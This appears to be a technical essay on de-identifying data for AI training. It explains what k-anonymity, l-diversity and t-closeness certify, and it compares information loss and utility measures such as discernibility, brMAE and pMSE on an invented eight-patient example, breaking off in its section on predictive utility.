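# Information loss, predictive utility and disclosure risk in de-identified AI training data: what the metrics can and cannot certify

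## De-identified training data and what a certificate has to state

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for altering records about people so that others can analyse the records without learning confidential facts about anyone in particular. It developed in national statistical institutes, which must publish detailed figures while keeping respondents' answers secret. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the protection of published tables of totals as the oldest part of the field. The newest part concerns microdata, which are files with one row per person. Machine learning mostly needs microdata, because a model that predicts an outcome for a patient has to be trained on examples of individual patients. The methods and metrics of disclosure control have therefore become part of AI development. De-identification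 is the general name for altering data so that records are harder to tie to people, and the term does not imply any particular level of safety. The release is the altered dataset given to whoever trains the model, whether or not anyone publishes it.

Organisations de-identify data before training largely because the holder of the data and the builder of the model are often different parties. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing*, Fung, Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that passes patient records to an outside medical centre. The hospital can't just send finished results, because it may lack the expertise to do the analysis or may not know which analyses the centre will try. It may trust the centre but cannot vouch for every employee there, so Fung and colleagues treat the recipient as a possible attacker. Encryption helps little, since the analyst has to be able to read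 the data. Data holders also have legal duties of confidentiality, and they worry that people who stop trusting them will stop giving honest answers.

De-identification starts with deleting names, but that is not enough. The Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical data on about 135,000 employees and their families. Believing the data were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold a copy to industry. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and linking it to the medical file by postal code, birth date and sex. Six people on the list had the birth date of William Weld, then the state's governor. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his postal code. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that these three attributes probably made 87% of the US population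 unique.

### Attributes, transformations and the control cycle

*Survey on Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Data Publishing* (Carvalho, Moniz and colleagues, 2022) sorts the columns of a file by what an intruder could do with them. Identifiers, such as a name or social security number, point to a person directly. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex or place of residence, can single a person out when combined. Sensitive attributes, such as a disease or political opinion, are the facts worth protecting.

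In this invented example, a hospital has removed the names from eight patients' records. Age and district are the quasi-identifiers. Readmission is the sensitive attribute and also the outcome a model would predict.

| Age | District | Readmitted (1 = yes) | Quasi-identifiers in Release A | Quasi-identifiers in Release B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | N | 0 | 22–26, N | 22–37 |
| 26 | N | 0 | 22–26, N | 22–37 |
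| 31 | S | 1 | 31–37, S | 22–37 |
| 37 | S | 0 | 31–37, S | 22–37 |
| 42 | N | 1 | 42–48, N | 42–62 |
| 48 | N | 1 | 42–48, N | 42–62 |
| 55 | S | 0 | 55–62, S | 42–62 |
| 62 | S | 1 | 55–62, S | 42–62 |

Both releases leave the readmission column unchanged and use two transformations on other data. Generalisation replaces a value with a coarser one, such as age 42 with the band 42–48. Suppression deletes a value, a column or a whole record, as with the district in Release B.

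Four other transformations are common. Noise addition changes a number by a random amount, so 42 might become 44. Swapping exchanges values between records. For example, swapping the districts of the 37-year-old and the 42-year-old keeps the count for each district right but makes both rows false. Microaggregation groups similar records and replaces their values with the group average, so the patients aged 22 and 26 would both appear as 24. To make synthetic data, the holder fits a statistical model to the original rows and draws artificial rows from it.

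The choice of de-identification method matters to the recipient because generalisation and suppression remove detail but leave every remaining value true, while noise, swapping and synthesis deliberately introduce error. Fung and colleagues mention that pharmaceutical researchers looking for unknown side effects may have to examine the records of actual patients. Randomised or synthetic records are of little use to them.

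Data holders apply these tools in a loop. In Carvalho and colleagues' version, the holder removes the identifiers or replaces them with pseudonyms, then measures the disclosure risk and usefulness of the remaining data. The holder then transforms the data, measures both again and compares the results with set thresholds. If either result misses its threshold, the holder adjusts the parameters or tries another method. In the handbook's chapter on *Microdata*, a disclosure scenario comes before any measurement. This is a realistic assumption about what an intruder knows and what outside data could be matched to the file. For a public file, the scenario might be a nosy neighbour who knows that somebody took part in the survey. For a file released to a licensed researcher, it might only be the chance that the researcher recognises a famous case. According to the same chapter, there is no general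 agreement on the best way to measure risk, and acceptable levels differ from country to country.

Releases A and B could be two rounds of this loop. Release A shows that in district N both older patients went back to hospital and neither younger patient did, while in district S age made no difference. Release B makes the patients harder to tell apart, but it no longer shows this pattern.

### Identity, attribute and membership disclosure

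Identity disclosure occurs when an intruder links a known person to a particular record. Attribute disclosure occurs when the intruder learns something new about the person, with or without finding that person's record. Membership disclosure occurs when the intruder learns whether the person is in the data.

The eight patients show that attribute disclosure can occur without identity disclosure. Suppose a neighbour knows that a 42-year-old from district N is in the data. Only one row of the original table matches, so she can identify the patient. In Release A two rows match, and she cannot tell which is the patient's. But the hospital readmitted both of these patients, so she still learns with certainty that the 42-year-old was readmitted.

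The choice of age bands can reveal whether someone is in the data. Neither release has a band that covers age 39, so anyone can conclude that a 39-year-old acquaintance is not among the patients. That is harmless here, but in an addiction clinic's records, whether someone is a patient would itself be confidential.

Carvalho and colleagues list another kind of disclosure, inferential disclosure, in which an intruder uses statistical patterns in a release to predict a private fact about someone who may never have been in the file. They exclude it from their analysis because such predictions concern aggregate behaviour, not individuals. This omission is awkward for AI training, because models are usually built to make predictions about people outside the file.

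### k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness

The best-known conditions on a release are all defined on equivalence classes, which are groups of records that share the same quasi-identifier values. Release A has four classes of two records each, and Release B has two classes of four.

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least k times. Release A is therefore 2-anonymous and Release B is 4-anonymous. An intruder who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers can link that person to a specific record with confidence of at most 1/k, which is one half for Release A and one quarter for Release B.

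The definition puts no condition on the sensitive attribute, which is how the neighbour succeeded. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this the homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and estimate how often it would be possible. Their example is a table of 60,000 records with a sensitive attribute that has three possible values and is unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. Making the table 5-anonymous gives about 12,000 classes. By chance alone, about one class in 81 will have the same sensitive value in every record, which exposes about 740 people.

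Their remedy, l-diversity, requires every equivalence class to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The phrase has several exact readings:

- Distinct l-diversity requires at least l different values in each class.
- Entropy l-diversity requires −Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l in each class, where p(s) is the share of its records with sensitive value s. The left side grows as the values become more evenly spread.
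- Recursive (c, l)-diversity requires r₁ < c(r_l + r_(l+1) + … + r_m), where r_i is the count of the i-th most frequent value in the class and m is the number of different values. It keeps the commonest value from dominating.

Release A fails all of these for l = 2, because two of its classes each contain only one value. Release B has both outcomes in each class, so it is distinct 2-diverse. Its outcome shares of one quarter and three quarters give an entropy that corresponds to an l of only about 1.75, so it fails entropy 2-diversity. It meets the recursive condition for l = 2 whenever c is greater than 3.

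Machanavajjhala and colleagues argue that an attacker facing l well-represented values needs l − 1 damaging pieces of background knowledge to rule out all but one of them. This is a sensible way to think about a long list of diagnoses, but it offers little reassurance for a yes/no outcome, the usual target of a simple classifier, because l cannot exceed 2 and one such piece of knowledge is therefore enough.

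Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, found a deeper fault in l-diversity, which ignores how common each value is in the whole dataset. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus, and half the members of one equivalence class are positive. The class passes every version of 2-diversity, yet the release raises the apparent chance that a member is infected from 1% to 50%. Different values can also be similar in meaning, as when a class contains three different stomach diseases. Li and colleagues tested for this on 30,162 US census records, with occupation as the sensitive attribute, sorted into three groups of related jobs. Of the 21 minimally generalised tables that satisfied entropy 2-diversity, 13 had at least one class whose members all fell into a single group. One table revealed the occupational group of 916 people in this way.

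A table satisfies t-closeness if, in every equivalence class, the distribution of the sensitive attribute lies within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. When all values count as equally far apart, it reduces to D = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|, where p_i is the share of value i in the class and q_i its share in the whole table. For a yes/no outcome, D is the difference between the rate in the class and the rate in the whole table. Half of the eight patients were readmitted to hospital. In Release A, the class 42–48, N has a readmission rate of 100%, so D is 0.5, the largest value this table allows. In Release B, the two classes have rates of 25% and 75%, so D is 0.25 for both.

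| Measure | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| k | 2 | 4 |
| Largest l, distinct | 1 | 2 |
| Largest l, entropy | 1 | about 1.75 |
| Smallest t | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Greatest confidence about one patient's outcome | 100% | 75% |

t-closeness is based on the assumption that anyone who shares data intends to reveal the overall distribution, so it limits only what an observer can learn about particular people beyond that. It does not address identity disclosure, and Li and colleagues suggest combining it with k-anonymity. They also admit that t is hard to interpret. A rise in probability from 1% to 11% gives the same distance, 0.1, as a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first is an elevenfold increase and the second an increase of a quarter.

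None of the three conditions protects against membership disclosure. Fung and colleagues list conditions that do address it, including δ-presence and differential privacy. δ-presence bounds how confidently an attacker can infer that a person is in the table, and differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a procedure's outputs.

### The four parts of a certificate

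Statements such as "the data are 4-anonymous" or "re-identification risk is below 5%" sound like general assurances of safety. They are much narrower, and it takes four pieces of information to see how narrow. A certificate is a claim that states its object, the property guaranteed, the attackers or uses covered, and the assumptions on which it holds. Claims about risk name attackers, and claims about usefulness name uses, such as a particular prediction task. For the 2-anonymity of Release A, the parts are these:

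| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | The eight rows of Release A |
| Property | Each combination of age band and district occurs at least twice, so a link to one row is correct with probability at most ½ |
| Attackers covered | People who know a patient's age and district and nothing else of use |
| Assumptions | Age and district are the only quasi-identifiers; each patient has one row |

The certificate here covers a table. A model trained on Release A has no rows to count, so a comparable claim about the model needs a separate argument.

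A certificate has to state whether the property it certifies holds for every person or only on average, because a low average risk can hide people at high risk. According to *《自然》发文提示：用个人数据训练医疗AI有泄露隐私的风险* (2026), a report on a *Nature* paper in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, earlier work on medical AI had mostly assessed risk across whole datasets. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead assessed it for individual patients in seven large clinical datasets. Their membership inference attacks, which test whether a given person's record was used to train a model, identified targeted individuals almost without error.

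Some restriction on the attacker is unavoidable. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that an attacker should learn nothing extra about anyone from published data. Cynthia Dwork later proved that useful data cannot meet this standard. Fung and colleagues retell an example in which an attacker knows that Alice is five years younger than the average American woman. Publishing the average age then reveals Alice's age, whether or not she is in the data. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) treats this as typical of privacy research, where intuitive goals often turn out to be impossible.

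An attacker the certificate does not cover need not be sophisticated. The 37-year-old from district S knows that he did not return to hospital. If he also knows that a 31-year-old from his district is in Release A, he can remove his own row from their shared class and conclude that the other patient did, even though the release is still 2-anonymous.

The assumptions deserve the most suspicion because the data holder often cannot check them. Sweeney's definition assumes that the holder can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources, and Sweeney acknowledges that people become easier to identify when the holder misjudges this. Adding more quasi-identifiers to be safe makes the data coarser, because the records in a class must then agree on more attributes. Repeated records also weaken the protection. Fung and colleagues note that if every patient has at least three rows, a class of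 k rows covers at most k/3 patients.

The method used to form classes can also affect disclosure risk. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that k-anonymity can be partly reversible when a deterministic procedure generalises as little as possible and the attacker knows this. In Release A, for example, the bands begin and end at the ages of real patients, so a reader who knows the rule can recover all eight ages, though not which patient in a mixed class went back to hospital. The same paper favours probabilistic k-anonymity, a variant that drops the counting rule and directly requires the risk of re-identification to be at most 1/k.

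### Proofs, estimates and passed tests

Certificates also differ in the kind of evidence behind them. Anyone can prove that Release A is 2-anonymous by counting its rows, and the limit of one half follows from that count and the assumptions. According to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), the main advantage of fixing a privacy condition in advance, over the older practice of adjusting and re-measuring, is that the holder may no longer need to measure disclosure risk afterwards. This is true only for the kind of disclosure the condition covers. Release A meets its condition but still reveals the outcomes of four of the eight patients to anyone who knows their age and district.

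If the eight patients are a sample from a larger population, the hospital may want to know how many combinations of age and district belong to just one person in that population. It usually has to estimate this population uniqueness because it rarely has the data to count those combinations. Carvalho and colleagues describe one approach, which treats the number of people with each combination as a Poisson variable with mean μ, so that the probability of exactly one such person is μe^(−μ). This probability is about 37% when μ is 1 and about 7% when μ is 4. Adding the probabilities across combinations gives the expected number of unique people. Different models can give different results for the same file, and the result also depends on how well the sample determines μ.

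To test a release by trial record linkage, the hospital acts as the intruder and tries to match the original records to the released rows. It can count the correct matches because it knows the true pairs. If it uses age and district and guesses at random within each class, it will on average match four of the eight patients correctly in Release A and two in Release B. Release B would pass a threshold of three correct matches. Carvalho and colleagues recommend assuming an intruder who knows all the original values. When the hospital also matches on readmission, the expected number of correct matches rises to six for Release A and four for Release B, so Release B fails.

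## Information loss: how far the released data differ from the original

Testing a release by record linkage is only half of the control cycle, because the hospital also has to measure how much information the recipient loses through its alterations. Information loss measures do this by comparing the release with the original data, without considering any particular use. A measure tied to the actual use would be better, as *Microdata* accepts, but data holders seldom know what recipients will do with the data. *De-identifying a public use microdata file*, on Canadian hospital discharge records, points out that one purpose of a public file is to encourage new kinds of analysis. Making a separate version for each use would not solve the problem, because recipients who combined the versions might learn more than any single version reveals.

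Statisticians have therefore built many general measures. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a 2018 survey that counted 78 metrics. The common ones measure how much coarser the released values are, how much the values, their distributions or the results of standard analyses have changed, or how easily a model can tell the released file from the original.

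### Penalties for generalisation and suppression

The crudest measure of information loss is a count of deleted values. *De-identifying a public use microdata file* acknowledges that this measure has known faults but defends it because an experienced analyst can interpret it at a glance.

Bayardo and Agrawal, in *Data Privacy Through Optimal k-Anonymization*, instead charge each record for the number of records that now look the same. A record in an equivalence class of size |E| costs |E|, so the whole class costs |E|². A deleted record costs |D|, the number of rows in the file, because nobody can tell it apart from any other record. The total is the discernibility metric:

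C_DM = Σ |E|² (over classes with at least k records) + Σ |D|·|E| (over smaller classes, which the holder deletes)

Release A's four classes of two score 4 × 2² = 16, and Release B's two classes of four score 32. The original table would score 8, and eight identical rows would score 64. Deleting the two oldest patients from Release A would raise its score to 28. *Protecting participants or population?* (2025) warns that the metric has no fixed scale and can become very large. A file of a million rows can score anywhere from a million to a trillion, so the metric is useful only for comparing releases of the same file.

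Average class size is an even simpler measure, at 2 for Release A and 4 for Release B. A common version divides it by k, giving |D| / (number of classes × k). *CAVG*, a page in the k-anonymization software documentation, treats a score of 1 as ideal because classes larger than k lose information unnecessarily. Release A scores 1 at k = 2, and Release B scores 1 at k = 4. This means that neither release is coarser than its own k required, but not that the two are equally informative.

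*Secure k-Anonymization over Encrypted Databases* (2021) notes that a program can compute discernibility and average class size from class sizes alone. This is convenient when the data are encrypted, but it means neither figure depends on how different the merged values were. Suppose the hospital had instead paired the patients aged 22 and 48, 26 and 42, 31 and 62, and 37 and 55. Each pair shares a district, and discernibility would still be 16, but the age bands would be 16 to 31 years wide instead of 4 to 7.

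Iyengar (2002), in *Transforming Data to Satisfy Privacy Constraints*, proposed a loss metric that does depend on width. For a number generalised to a band from L_i to U_i, in a column that runs from L to U, the penalty is

(U_i − L_i) / (U − L)

For a category, the loss is (M_P − 1) / (M − 1), where M is the number of possible values and M_P is the number that the generalised value covers. Iyengar's example has eight types of work. Replacing "state government" with "government", which covers three of them, gives a loss of 2/7. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* defines the normalised certainty penalty the same way for numbers, but for a generalised category it uses the share of values covered, here 3/8. A suppressed value has a loss of 1 under either rule.

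The eight patients' ages span 40 years. The bands in Release A are 4, 6, 6 and 7 years wide, so the average age penalty is 0.14. The district is intact and costs nothing, which brings the average over both attributes to 0.07. In Release B the bands are 15 and 20 years wide, the age penalty is 0.44, the missing district costs 1, and the average is 0.72. (Iyengar adds the columns up instead of averaging them, which doubles both figures.)

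The range penalty is sensitive to outliers. One extra patient aged 102 would double the range and halve every other patient's age penalty, even though their age bands would be as wide as before. Iyengar also assumes that every column matters equally, because the use of the data is unknown.

Non-uniform entropy measures loss by the probability of correctly guessing a record's original value from its released value (*Geographic Partitioning Techniques for the Anonymization of Health Care Data*, 2015), rather than by width. The loss for each value is −log₂ of that probability, in bits. Each age band in Release A contains two ages, so each record loses 1 bit and the table loses 8. In Release B each record loses 2 bits for age and 1 for district, so the table loses 24. Deleting both columns would lose 32 bits, so the two releases lose 25% and 75% of the possible total. As *A Novel Geographic Partitioning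 System for Anonymizing Health Care Data* (2015) explains, the measure is non-uniform in that merging evenly spread values loses more information than merging values of which one dominates. If seven of the eight patients lived in district N, deleting the district would lose 4.3 bits instead of 8, because a guess of N would usually be right. The measure does not account for the distance between values, so merging ages 22 and 26 loses as much as merging 22 and 62.

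According to *Efficient and effective pruning strategies for health data de-identification*, earlier work has recommended non-uniform entropy for health data. Readers need to check whether a higher published figure means more information lost or more kept. *The Costs of Anonymization*, a study of patients with kidney disease, reports non-uniform entropy on a scale where 0% means that all information is lost.

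| Measure | Original | Release A | Release B | Both columns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discernibility | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Average class size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Range penalty, age only | 0 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Range penalty, age and district | 0 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Non-uniform entropy, share of maximum | 0% | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Release B is twice as bad as Release A by discernibility, three times as bad by entropy and ten times as bad by range. All three measures rank Release A as better, but measures can also disagree on which release is better. *Local Generalization and Bucketization Technique for Personalized Privacy Preservation* (2020) compared two variants of one method. One variant had a much lower discernibility penalty, but the other had a certainty penalty about 14% to 17% lower.

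None of these figures depend on the values in the readmission column. Release B hides the difference between the two districts, but the penalties would be the same if the districts did not differ. Iyengar's separate classification metric does use the outcome, so it measures predictive utility rather than information loss.

### Distances between values

Noise, swapping and microaggregation leave no bands to measure, so the natural check is to compare each released value with the one it replaced. With n records and p numeric columns, the mean absolute error is

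MAE = (1/np) Σ |x_ij − x′_ij|

where x_ij is the original value in row i and column j, and x′_ij is the released one. The mean squared error squares the differences and so punishes large changes more. Both require every released row to have an original partner. Synthetic rows have none, and *Microdata* mentions the workaround of pairing each with the nearest original record.

Suppose the hospital replaces the ages with pair means, as in microaggregation: 24, 24, 34, 34, 45, 45, 58.5 and 58.5. The mean absolute error is 2.9 years. Recording age in months would turn the same error into 34.5, and averaging it with an error in income would make no sense at all. Dividing each change by the original value removes the units, but the result explodes when an original value is close to zero. Yancey, Winkler and Creecy therefore proposed dividing by the spread of the column:

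IL1s = (1/np) Σ |x_ij − x′_ij| / (√2 · S_j)

where S_j is the standard deviation of column j in the original data. The divisor has a simple meaning: √2 · S_j is the standard deviation of the difference between two people drawn at random. For the eight ages S is 14.1 years, so IL1s is 2.875 / 19.9, or about 0.14. *Microdata*, which calls the measure IL1, objects that it becomes infinite when a column hardly varies, which leaves the holder with no way to compare two releases.

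Value distances can also greatly overstate information loss. SDC Practice's practical guide *Measuring Utility and Information Loss* advises against using them after any method that exchanges values between records. Such methods make the distances large even if the totals and averages are unchanged.

A different complaint is that these distances have no upper limit. *Microdata* reports an argument by Trottini that information loss should have one, because the holder has to trade it off against disclosure risk, which cannot exceed 100%. Chaibub Neto (2023), in *A note on bounded distance-based information loss metrics for statistical disclosure control*, meets this demand by using ranks. Each value gives way to its position in the column, from 1 to n, with ties broken to make every rank unique. The largest possible total change in ranks occurs when the order is exactly reversed, and dividing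 by that total gives a score between 0 and 1. For one column:

brMAE = Σ |r_i − r̃_i| / (2 Σ (n − 2k + 1))

Here r_i and r̃_i are the ranks before and after masking, and k in the denominator's sum runs from 1 to n/2, or to (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. With eight patients that sum is 16, so the full denominator is 32. Chaibub Neto defines a squared version, brMSE, in the same way.

To find out what is lost by switching to ranks, Chaibub Neto masked two standard test files with microaggregation, two kinds of noise and rank swapping, gradually increasing the strength of each method. The results fell in nearly the same order under the bounded and unbounded measures. On one file, for example, the rank correlation between brMAE and the strength of masking was 0.98 for microaggregation and 0.95 for correlated noise. This is decent evidence that the bounded scores rise when a data holder strengthens one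 method, but weaker support for using them to choose between methods, because each correlation covers a single method at different strengths.

Converting values to ranks also discards their size. If the hospital multiplied every age by ten, brMAE would be 0. The pair means above contain four ties, so their brMAE can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, depending on how the software breaks the ties. *On some consequences of the permutation paradigm for data anonymization* (2017) also uses ranks, but it measures how far masking shifts the ranks of two attributes relative to each other, which is closer to what an analyst studying relationships between attributes needs.

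*Microdata* describes another bounded score, λ, which Młodak, Pietrzak and Józefowski applied to a Polish survey of accidents at work. Each numeric value contributes (2/π) · arctan |x′ − x|, which runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the average over all values. The handbook recommends λ because users can understand it easily. But the formula doesn't correct for units, so the pair means give a λ of 0.78 with ages in years and 0.18 with ages in decades. A loss of 0.2 in rank order and a 0.2 chance of re-identification are different kinds of quantity, although the bound makes them look comparable and some holders average loss scores with risks.

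### Distances between distributions

An analyst who wants only overall patterns does not care which patient has which value. For such uses it is enough that the shares of each value stay the same. If p_i is the share of category i in the original data and q_i its share in the release, two standard distances are:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)
- Hellinger distance: √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i))

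Hellinger distance and KL divergence are both 0 when each category has the same share in the original and released data. Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, but KL divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite when a category that exists in the original is missing from the release.

The choice of table matters more than the choice of formula. In the previous section's example, the 37-year-old and the 42-year-old swap districts. Each district still has four patients, so both distances are 0 for the district column. But in the table of district by readmission, the four cells go from two patients each to three, one, one and three. The readmission rate was 50% in both districts and is now 25% in N and 75% in S. For this table, the KL divergence is 0.14 (with natural logarithms) and the Hellinger distance is 0.18. *Microdata* also gives a simpler measure, the sum of the absolute differences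 between cell counts, which is 4 here.

Ideally, data holders would compare cross-tabulations of all columns at once, but such tables are mostly empty. In *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021) describe a six-variable table with 14,000 cells, only about 3,500 of which held any original or synthetic records. To test various measures, they generated 1,000 synthetic files from a correct model and 1,000 from a model that destroyed every relationship, using two to six variables. They then expressed the gap between the two groups on each measure in standard deviations of the correct group. With six variables, the gap was 267 for a statistic proportional to the squared Hellinger distance, but only 26 for the likelihood ratio, a scaled form of KL divergence. The likelihood ratio did worse because the software has to drop cells that are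 empty in either file, and those cells contain much of the evidence.

### Comparisons of analyses

Another approach is to run ordinary analyses on both files and compare the results. Replacing ages with pair means keeps the average age at exactly 40.4 and reduces the variance of age by 5%. The correlation between age and readmission is 0.41 in both files. An analyst interested in these figures loses very little, although IL1s is 0.14.

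For larger files, *Microdata* compares whole matrices of covariances, correlations and principal components, averaging the differences over all cells. It identifies correlations as the best guide for regression, but says that no single number seems to capture every structural change. It also presents γ, a bounded score from the same Polish work as λ. To compute γ, the holder inverts each file's correlation matrix, scales the diagonal of each inverse to a common length and measures the distance between the two diagonals. With only two variables, γ misses any change in their correlation, contrary to the handbook's claim that it takes all connections between variables into account. The two diagonal entries of each inverse are then always equal, so γ is 0 even if masking reduces a correlation from 0.9 to 0.

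Anonymisation can preserve one statistic in a file while distorting another. In SDC Practice's worked example, it changed the mean of an income variable by only 2%, from 480 to 490, but raised the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 34 to 67. The file would still be fairly safe to use for studying average income, but anyone using it to study inequality would be badly misled.

Estimates from a sample are uncertain anyway, so a sensible comparison takes their confidence intervals into account. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, use the interval overlap:

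IO = ½ [ (min(u_o, u_s) − max(l_o, l_s)) / (u_o − l_o) + (min(u_o, u_s) − max(l_o, l_s)) / (u_s − l_s) ]

l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, o marks the original data, and s marks the synthetic or otherwise altered data. Identical intervals score 1, and intervals that do not touch score below 0. Snoke and colleagues pair this overlap measure with the standardised difference, the change in the estimate divided by its original standard error.

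SDC Practice reports the intervals from a wage regression before and after anonymisation. The interval for the effect of gender moves from (−0.658, −0.328) to (−0.716, −0.363), an overlap of 0.87. The estimated effect of a year of education falls by a third, from 0.021 to 0.014, yet its overlap is higher, at 0.92, because both its intervals are wide enough to include zero. A high overlap may therefore reflect only an imprecise original estimate.

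Interval overlap can also make a release look closer to the original than it is when the data holder used the same relationship to create it. Snoke and colleagues made synthetic versions of 40,857 household records from the 1901 census of Scotland. One version contained impossible negative values for household counts, yet its median interval overlap was 0.82 in a regression of working status, because the synthesis had used a very similar model. The version with the best general scores had an overlap of only 0.32 in that regression. Another version had an overlap of 0.84 for working status but −0.53 in a regression of the number of rooms, which the synthesis models did not closely match.

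### Distinguishability and pMSE

The propensity score mean-squared error, or pMSE, replaces a list of separate comparisons with one question: can a model tell which file a record came from? Snoke and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Stack the n₁ original rows on top of the n₂ altered rows, giving N rows.
2. Add a column that is 0 for original rows and 1 for altered rows.
3. Fit a model that predicts this column from the other columns.
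4. Use the model to give each row a propensity score p̂_i, the predicted probability that the row is altered.
5. Calculate pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂_i − c)², where c = n₂/N is the share of altered rows.

If the files are indistinguishable, every score equals c and pMSE is 0. When the files are the same size, c is ½, and pMSE reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model identifies every row correctly.

Stacking the swapped table under the original gives 16 rows. Among patients in district N without readmission, two rows are original and three are altered, so p̂ is 3/5. Among those with readmission, two are original and one is altered, so p̂ is 1/3. In district S, the original and altered counts are reversed. The squared difference between p̂ and ½ is 0.01 for ten rows and 1/36 for the other six, for an average of 0.017.

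Whether 0.017 is small depends on how much difference chance alone would produce. Snoke and colleagues derived the expected pMSE for a "correct synthesis", meaning synthetic data drawn from a model that matches the source of the original data. For a logistic regression with k parameters (a different k from that of k-anonymity) it is

E[pMSE] = (k − 1)(1 − c)² c / N

The pMSE ratio is the observed pMSE divided by the value expected from a correct synthesis, so it should be close to 1 if the synthesis is correct. The alternative is to subtract the expected value and divide by the standard deviation, but they think this version may be oversensitive to small differences, since real data never follow a model exactly.

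A raw pMSE is hard to interpret without comparing it with the value expected from a correct synthesis. *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) reports an average pMSE of 0.009 as evidence of high utility but gives no threshold. In one of Snoke and colleagues' simulations, with 5,000 original and 5,000 synthetic records and 56 parameters, a correct synthesis averaged 0.0007, and one that ignored correlations of 0.1 between the variables averaged 0.014. In that simulation, 0.009 would be 13 times the expected value. The expected value for the youth survey would be different, so readers can conclude little from the raw figure alone.

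pMSE depends on the model chosen in step 3. A logistic regression on age alone cannot separate the pair means from the original ages, because the averages are equal, so pMSE is 0, the best possible score. A decision tree that splits finely enough separates them perfectly, because no original patient is exactly 24, 34, 45 or 58.5, so pMSE for the same release is 0.25, the worst possible score. Snoke and colleagues found the same problem in 8,721 records from the Scottish Health Survey. They built one synthetic version by sampling each column independently, which destroys every relationship between columns. With a propensity model that had no interactions, the ratio was 1.30, close to ideal. Adding interactions between pairs of variables raised it to 18.5.

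Raab and colleagues conclude that the choice of propensity model matters more than the choice of measure. They show that many seemingly different measures are rescaled versions of one another, and that nearly all had correlations above 0.9 across 120 three-way tables from one synthetic file. They recommend using a tree model to compare whole files and checking small tables one by one to find faults. In their example, the ratio for body weight was 53 because the synthesis had created too many missing values. Generating weight earlier in the sequence reduced the ratio to 0.3.

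They suggest that ratios below 10, or better still below 3, are usually good enough. This is a rule of thumb from experience. Snoke and colleagues write that their standardised measures do not depend on sample size, but that holds only for a correct synthesis. When the release contains a real error, pMSE stays roughly constant as the file grows, while the value expected from a correct synthesis shrinks, so the ratio rises. The swapped table has a ratio of 0.7, which would pass, although the formula is meant for much larger samples. A file of 8,000 patients with the same distortion would have a ratio of about 700.

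### Reading a low score and choosing a measure

An information loss score certifies how close the released file is to the original in the respect measured. A brMAE of 0 proves that masking kept the order of the values, and identical district counts prove that each district's share is unchanged. Concluding that the release is useful also requires assuming that the recipient's analysis depends on the measured property and little else.

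No score has a natural threshold below which a release is good enough. A release that scored zero on every measure would be the original data, with no protection. Above zero, scores vary with the units, the range of the data, the number of records or the choice of model, and the tolerable error depends on the use. Sampling error is the best candidate for a principled limit. SDC Practice considers a release valid for a given regression if the new estimates fall within the original confidence intervals and the intervals overlap greatly. This standard is reasonable, but it has to be checked separately for each estimate.

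Official guidance therefore leaves the choice of measure to judgement. *Microdata*, part of the current official handbook, tells data holders to start with what users want most. If users want to compare distributions, the holder should give priority to measures of how much the distributions have changed. If they want to study relationships between variables, the holder should compare contingency tables for categorical variables and correlations for numerical ones. The handbook also adopts Winkler's minimum standard, under which a protected file is analytically valid if it roughly preserves means and covariances in a few subgroups, the totals of a few tables and at least one feature of the distribution. SDC Practice adds that the measure should suit the masking method, and suggests using benchmark figures that matter in the field, such as poverty rates for income data.

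The handbook describes two ways to set the levels of risk and information loss. The holder can fix a maximum risk and minimise information loss, or fix a maximum loss and minimise risk. The handbook acknowledges that either maximum is arbitrary. Statistical offices mostly take the first approach because the law obliges them to protect confidentiality, and Młodak and colleagues describe the same practice. The handbook also advises holders to calculate expected information loss for the whole file and, where possible, for each variable. It recommends giving users the loss figures but keeping the measured disclosure risks confidential.

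## Predictive utility: how well models trained on released data perform

Predictive utility directly measures how well a model trained on the released data performs. A recipient who wants to train a model on the hospital's data cares more about this than about how far the release differs from the original. To measure it, the holder trains one model on the release and another on the original data, then compares their performance. This takes more work than calculating an information loss score, and the holder has to guess what the recipient will try to predict. But the result is in terms the recipient understands, such as the number of readmissions the model misses.

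### Specifying the comparison

A claim that a release "keeps 95% of performance" means little unless it specifies the task, the learner, the performance measure, the baseline and the test set. The task is the outcome to predict and the columns available to predict it. The learner is the training algorithm and its settings.

The simplest performance measure is accuracy, the share of people for whom the prediction is right. It is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. If 5% of patients return to hospital, a model that predicts no readmissions at all is 95% accurate and useless. Many experiments therefore use the F-score, which combines precision, the share of predicted cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds:

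F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model that predicts no readmissions has an F-score of 0.

The usual baseline is a model trained on the original data, and the usual result is a relative change:

change = 100 × (P_release − P_original) / P_original

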